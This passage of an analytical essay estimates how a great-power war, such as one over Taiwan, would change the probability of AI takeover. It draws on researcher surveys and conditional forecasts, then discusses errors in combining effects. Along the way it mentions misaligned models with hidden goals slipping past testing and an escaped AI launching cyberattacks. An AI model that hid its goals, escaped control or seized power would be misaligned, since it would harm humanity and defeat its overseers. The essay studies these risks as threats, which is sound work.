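To combine the two, we need to know how much of the total risk comes from each. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports an August 2020 survey of 135 AI safety and governance researchers, 75 of whom responded. They were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then to estimate the chance that each of several scenarios was the cause. Three of the scenarios were takeovers: a fast one by a single system, and the two parts of Christiano's *What failure looks like*. The median estimate for each of the three was between 10% and 12.5%.

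If we count both parts of Christiano's account as gradual, about a third of the takeover risk is fast. Suppose the total is 10%, and a war would cut the fast part by a fifth and raise the gradual part by a fifth:

| Kind of takeover | Without the war | With the war |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| Gradual | 6.7% | 8.0% |
| Total | 10.0% | 10.7% |

The war would lower the total if more than half of the risk came from fast takeovers. The survey's answers are shares of the risk assuming a catastrophe has happened, so they can be used to weight proportional changes like these. They are not the probability that each theory of takeover is true, so it would be a mistake to use them to average percentage-point changes.

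These weights are also weak evidence. Clarke and colleagues found that, for each scenario, at least one respondent gave a chance of 70% or more. Respondents' median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and 69% said they considered the fast scenario less likely than when they entered the field. They answered years before AI wrote most of a leading developer's code, so it is reasonable to give fast takeovers more than a third of the weight today.

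### Conditional forecasts about conflict

The 2020 survey included war as a separate cause of catastrophe. It defined this scenario as a war, made worse by AI, in which people deliberately use weapons that destroy humanity's future. The answers therefore don't show how a war would change the odds of takeover. Clarke commented that he expected some kinds of cooperation to make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely.

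A conditional forecast comes closer to what we need because it estimates how likely one event is if another happens. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected several about AI. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people and turned their ideas into 75 questions about events that might change estimates of AI risk. They then put some of these questions to AI experts and to superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting near-term events.

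One question described an AI arms race by 2030. The experts' estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 were on average 1.1 times as high if the race happened, a rise of less than two percentage points from their average estimate of 17%. The superforecasters' estimates, which averaged 0.25%, did not change on average.

This is weak evidence that an arms race matters little. Only four experts and eight superforecasters answered the question, and the answer could be "yes" in two ways. In one, the American and Chinese governments both spend heavily on AI while their researchers collaborate less and their economies stay close in size. In the other, private investment is very high and no technology company dominates, which could happen even between friendly countries. The forecasters also had to estimate the odds of extinction, which McCaslin and colleagues defined as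 fewer than 5,000 people left alive, so a takeover that spared more people would not count.

Another question was about governments using AI in controlling nuclear weapons. Seven superforecasters answered it, and on average the event would raise their estimates by half. One expert also suggested a question about misinformation together with violence on the scale of the Second World War, but the researchers never finished writing it.

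*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, FRI, 2024) describes an eight-week project in 2023 that brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Afterwards, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. If a war raised both estimates by a fifth, it would add four percentage points to the first and 0.02 to the second. The size of a conflict's effect therefore depends mostly on the baseline risk, and the disagreement over that baseline has little to do with conflict.

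The participants also forecast whether major powers would declare war on each other by 2030. The median forecast was 11.5% in the worried group and 2% among the sceptics. For the worried group, this was one of the questions whose answers would most change their estimates of AI risk. But the organisers thought most participants were considering everything they could infer about the world from such a war. A forecaster might expect more AI risk after a war because alarming progress in AI probably caused the war, even if the war itself did not add to the risk.

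Forecasts about Taiwan have the same problem. On Metaculus, 19 people put the chance of a Chinese invasion at 10% if China renounces force and 41% if it doesn't. The promise might restrain China, or China might make it only after deciding not to invade. Either could explain the gap, and the forecasts don't show which is right.

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), Metaculus invites the public to make conditional forecasts using the four most informative questions from the study by McCaslin and colleagues. The arms-race question ranked too low to be included.

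None of these forecasts compares the chance of takeover with and without a conflict while holding earlier AI progress fixed. A better survey would describe the state of AI on the day a war begins, then ask for b, d, f and r with and without the war. The easiest case to ask about would be a war that began for reasons unrelated to AI, because its outbreak would reveal less about AI progress. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* describes such a war as possible.

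### Common errors in combining effects

The formula makes it easy to count one effect twice. Suppose rivalry leads a developer to skip a test for hidden goals, so a misaligned model gets real power more often. That effect belongs in d. It shouldn't also raise f, which covers only cases in which the model has already got past testing. Raising f from 0.45 to 0.60 for the same reason would increase the rivalry total from 12.5% to 16.5%.

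The forum essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, which multiplies the chances of ten necessary steps, drew a similar objection. It put the chance of the first step, that people develop the necessary algorithms in time, at 60%. A reader pointed out that this figure already seemed to allow for practical failures, yet later steps also counted the risk that the algorithms would take too long to work.

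Another easy mistake is to treat delay as prevention. Setting r to zero does this and gives 9.0% for peace and 8.1% for the Taiwan war, so the war appears to make people safer. Any estimate that covers only takeovers before a certain date has the same flaw if the war merely pushes some of them past that date.

Multiplying average inputs assumes that they are independent. But a war that makes people hand over power carelessly may also be more likely to break their defences. Suppose the Taiwan war has an even chance of being mild, with d at 0.2 and f at 0.3, or severe, with d at 0.4 and f at 0.6. The averages are 0.3 and 0.45, as in the worked case. But d × f is 6% in the mild war and 24% in the severe one, so its average is 15%, not the 13.5% obtained by multiplying the averages. This raises the chance of takeover from 12.1% to 13.0%.

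The correction can also lower the estimate. If the severe war destroys more chip factories, so that b is 0.4 in that war and 0.8 in the mild one, the average chance of takeover falls to 11.2%. It is safer to calculate each version of a conflict separately and then average the totals.

Even that leaves out some interactions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) distinguishes linear paths to disaster from non-linear ones, in which small failures trigger one another and feed back on their causes. For example, a cyberattack by an escaped AI could start a crisis that leads armies to automate, and the automation could help the AI. A single multiplication can't represent that loop. Chin maps such paths as flowcharts, which don't need probabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues also say they don't know how their participants would change their estimates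 if several related events happened together.

### The other harms of war

An estimate of takeover risk covers only one of the ways a conflict can harm people. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists war between great powers as a catastrophic risk alongside loss of control, misuse and lasting authoritarian rule.

80,000 Hours puts the risk of an existential catastrophe caused directly by war at 0.05% to 2%, which allows for the chance that no great-power war happens. If the chance of such a war were 50%, the risk given a war would be 0.1% to 4%. Most of that range is larger than the 0.4 percentage points by which the Taiwan war reduced takeover risk compared with rivalry, and the range excludes deaths in a war that humanity survived.

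Lowering takeover risk would therefore not make a conflict desirable. Governments could also delay AI by agreement. If an agreed slowdown lowered b to 0.6 but left d and f at their peacetime values, and people used the extra time to halve r to 5%, the chance of takeover would be 8.0%, compared with 10.1% in the war with the same b and r.
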